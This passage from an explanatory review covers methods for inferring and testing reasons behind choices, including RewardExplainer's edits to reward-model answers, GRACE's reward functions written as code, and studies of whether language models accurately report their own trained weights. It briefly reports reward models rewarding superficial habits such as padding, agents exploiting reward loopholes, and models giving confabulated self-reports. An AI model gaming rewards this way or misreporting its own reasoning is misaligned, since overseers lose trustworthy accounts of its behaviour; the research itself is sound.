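The first row compares the named dimensions with random directions, which are a weak baseline. The researchers also tested the ten directions along which the options varied most, without naming them. These predicted film choices about as well as the named dimensions did, but predicted choices in dilemmas less well. Naming the dimensions therefore did not reduce accuracy, but for films most of the gain over random directions probably came from using directions with high variation.

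Editing helped in three of the four cases. A gain of 4.5 points is nearly one more correct prediction in every 20 choices. Since the edits mostly improved the predictions, people must have been adding something true about their preferences. With the settings used during the experiment, editing helped most after the first few choices and made little difference by the end. The largest gain came on the dilemmas, where people judged which action was "more ethical or understandable". They were correcting a statement of what counts in favour of an action, which is closer to a normative reason than to a motive. The films are the better comparison for the walker, but it is unclear why re-rating worked on them and keeping or removing did not.

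People who had kept or removed inferences about films clearly preferred the edited summary of their tastes to the unedited one, but the edited summary predicted their choices no better. During the experiment, the system gave their edits more weight than turned out to be best for predicting choices, so people saw summaries that stuck closely to what they had just said. Their approval is therefore poor evidence that a summary is true.

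Agreeing with a suggested reason is also easier than thinking of one, and in the choice-blindness experiments many people accepted a false account of their own choice. Researchers could measure this effect by adding a few inferences that contradict a person's choices and counting how many the person accepts.

### Changing the property an explanation names

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of a reward model's scores by running the model again on edited answers. Given two chatbot answers that the reward model has scored, a language model proposes properties that might account for the gap, such as "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity". A second language model then adds the property to the lower-scored answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scored one, which should lower its score. An explanation passes if both scores change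 as expected.

In one example, a user asked which of three animals were predators and which were prey. An answer that labelled each animal scored 5.1, and one that classified all three in a sentence scored 1.4. Adding labels to the second answer raised its score by 1.2, and removing them from the first lowered its score by 0.8. Labels therefore explain only part of the 3.7-point gap. The answers also disagreed about the elephant, which the first called neither and the second called prey.

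He and colleagues compared GPT-4o's explanations with those of three smaller models they had trained to prefer explanations that pass. The last column gives the best smaller model's result in each case.

| Reward model under test | GPT-4o's explanations that passed | Trained explainer's explanations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 35.6% | 48.4% |
| Skywork | 35.0% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral | 38.1% | 45.3% |

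When another language model was shown one of GPT-4o's explanations and asked which answer it described, it picked the higher-scored answer 75% to 79% of the time. Most of the explanations therefore named a real difference between the answers, but only a little over a third named one that moved the score in both directions. This is why an intervention is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation. Similarly, "quiet" and "shade" both describe the park, and only changing one of them can show which the walker responds to.

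However, the edits must change only what they are meant to change. One proposed explanation was that a reward model scored one answer about waves above another because it invited the user to say which type of wave they meant. Removing the invitation lowered the score by only 0.3. Adding one to the other answer raised its score by 2.5, but that edit also deleted an irrelevant question about waves on the moon. He and colleagues had two language models grade the edits from 1 to 10 for changing only what they should, and the averages were above 9, but one of the graders had also made the edits. Some explanations must also pass by luck, since almost any edit moves a score slightly up or down.

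The explanations also helped improve the reward model. The program found six superficial habits that RM-Mistral seemed to reward, including padding and needlessly precise statements of confidence. He and colleagues retrained the model on pairs in which the worse answer had been given one of these habits. Its accuracy on a test of such weaknesses rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 76.2%, so the explanations account for about 2.5 of the 8.5 points.

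### Why this is harder with a person

A reward model always gives the same answer the same score, but people's judgments vary. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. That is roughly the rate expected if each person picked the answer they liked better 80% of the time. Because choices vary in this way, a walker who takes a street the day after its trees are felled may not be responding to the missing shade.

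A reward model also returns a score, which shows small effects at once, whereas an observer of a person sees only which option they choose. If removing the trees made the park path worse by 0.3, the size of the smaller effect in the waves example, the walker's chance of taking it would fall from 0.88 to about 0.85. An observer would need about 1,500 mornings with trees and 1,500 without to detect that drop reliably.

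A program can cut one sentence from an answer and leave the rest unchanged, but cutting down the trees in a park would also let in road noise. An observer also cannot restore a person to their earlier state and try again. This matters because an intervention can change the preference it is supposed to measure. Wu cites studies in which secretly swapping people's choices between faces affected their later choices, and in which reversing their answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote.

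Such tests are still possible. Researchers can edit descriptions cleanly, as Morris and colleagues did with imaginary homes, but they are then asking about a home that nobody will live in.

### Rewards written as code

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, recover a reward from behaviour alone and write it as a short computer program. (An earlier system for teaching machines default rules has the same name but no connection with this one.) A language model sees recordings of an expert and of an agent acting at random, with no description of the task. It writes several candidate reward functions in Python. The system scores each candidate $r$ by how well it separates the two kinds of recording:

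$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\log D_r(s)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}\left[\log\left(1 - D_r(s)\right)\right], \qquad D_r(s) = \frac{\exp(r(s))}{\exp(r(s)) + \pi(a|s)}$$

$D_r(s)$ is the estimated probability that state $s$ came from the expert, and $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the learning agent takes the recorded action $a$ in that state. If $\pi(a|s)$ is 0.5, a reward of 2 makes $D_r(s)$ 0.94 and a reward of −2 makes it 0.21. A good reward function is therefore high in states the expert visits and low in other states.

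The language model then receives the states that a candidate got wrong and rewrites the code. The system keeps the best versions and repeats the process. In some tasks it also trains an agent on the best reward so far and adds that agent's recordings to the non-expert set, so that the next version must rule out any loophole the agent found.

On 20 tasks in a simulated maze, eight expert recordings per task were enough for the code to score every expert state in the test set above every non-expert state. An agent trained on a single program covering many tasks succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for one trained on the true reward. An agent trained by GAIL, an older neural-network method, succeeded 31% of the time with 2,000 recordings per task. GRACE did less well on a simulated humanoid, where each state is a long array of numbers, and Sapora and colleagues expect neural networks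 to remain better for images.

Readable code can express some things that a weighted sum can't, but it can still give the wrong reason. A line such as `if dark: reward -= 4` handles the walker who finds quiet paths frightening at night, and a similar condition could describe the effect of the church bell. Readers can also see what the program uses. Given the walker's 25 mornings, the language model might write `4 if quiet else 0` or `4 if shaded else 0`. Both are clear and fit equally well, but the second gives the wrong reason. The walker could read it and object, which they couldn't do with a neural network.

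Some lines of the reward code may not describe anything the expert wanted. In a maze task with two doors, an accurate reward left the learning agent stuck, so the researchers had the language model rewrite the code to make the reward rise steadily along the expert's route. The new version worked much better. But a reader could take the extra terms, which were added to help the agent learn, to mean that the expert enjoyed getting nearer to the goal, just as potential shaping made the walker seem to love reaching the pond.

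The expert in the maze was also a program that solves every task optimally. Only the phone tasks, such as setting a timer, used recordings of people, and these gave the system little chance to confuse what a person wanted with a mistake they made.

### Models that report their own weights

Researchers can't look up a person's true weights to check a stated reason, but they can train a language model to use weights they have set. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Each character had random weights on five attributes, so Macbeth, who chose between flats, was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The training data included 50 of each character's choices but not the weights.

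In separate conversations, the researchers then asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. They compared the answers with weights fitted to the models' choices, as Morris and colleagues had done with people.

| Correlation between reported and fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights, reported by a model without that training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained weights, reported by the trained model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
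| The same, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained weights, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained weights, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row rules out common sense as the main explanation for the second. To learn to report their weights, the models saw the correct weights for some characters and were then tested on others. In the last two rows, the models chose for new characters whose preferences had not been trained, and their reports still improved. This shows that the training generalises, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model's untrained choices for Jean Valjean probably follow common sense about what he would like, and its report could too.

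Plunkett and colleagues note that these figures are close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people. The comparison is loose, because one correlation pools all the characters' attributes and the other averages over individuals. They don't claim that the models introspected. Training on the choices may simply have disposed the models to describe themselves correctly.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) discuss that doubt in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. They credit the study with strong controls but point out that accurate reports may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring a decision as it happens. Their own experiments concern other studies, in which models seemed to report on their internal states. In one case, simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so the task did not require access to internal states.

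The closest replication came in October. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the first experiment on Qwen3, a family of open models, without any training in reporting. Models of every size learned to choose correctly. Only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report its weights accurately, and in two of the smaller ones the reports tended to point the wrong way. A tuned version of the largest model learned to choose long before it learned to explain:

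| Point in training | Choices match the intended weights | Reports match the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Late | 0.92 | 0.83 |

An observer who saw only the choices would hardly have noticed the difference between these two models, so Atkinson and colleagues examined the models' internal components. They trained 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and measured which components mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The overlap averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 means the two tasks use the components in the same proportions. They also switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of their normal behaviour.

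This comes closer than any questionnaire to meeting Davidson's requirement that a reason must have caused the action. However, it distinguishes groups of models better than individual models, and some models that reported their weights accurately had very little overlap. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", which reports the right weights through a process unconnected with its choices. People could do this too. For example, a walker might say "because it's quiet" only because everyone says so, and happen to be right.

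Other evidence on self-report is mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that language models can have special access to their own workings in some tasks, but not universally or reliably. Some of the language-model judges that Wu tested accepted a swapped choice as their own. But in the experiments in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models trained to explain themselves did so better than other models trained to explain them, even when the other models were more capable. A language model that guesses why the walker chose the park lacks this advantage because it has to judge from the outside, like the paid observers in Morris and colleagues' studies.
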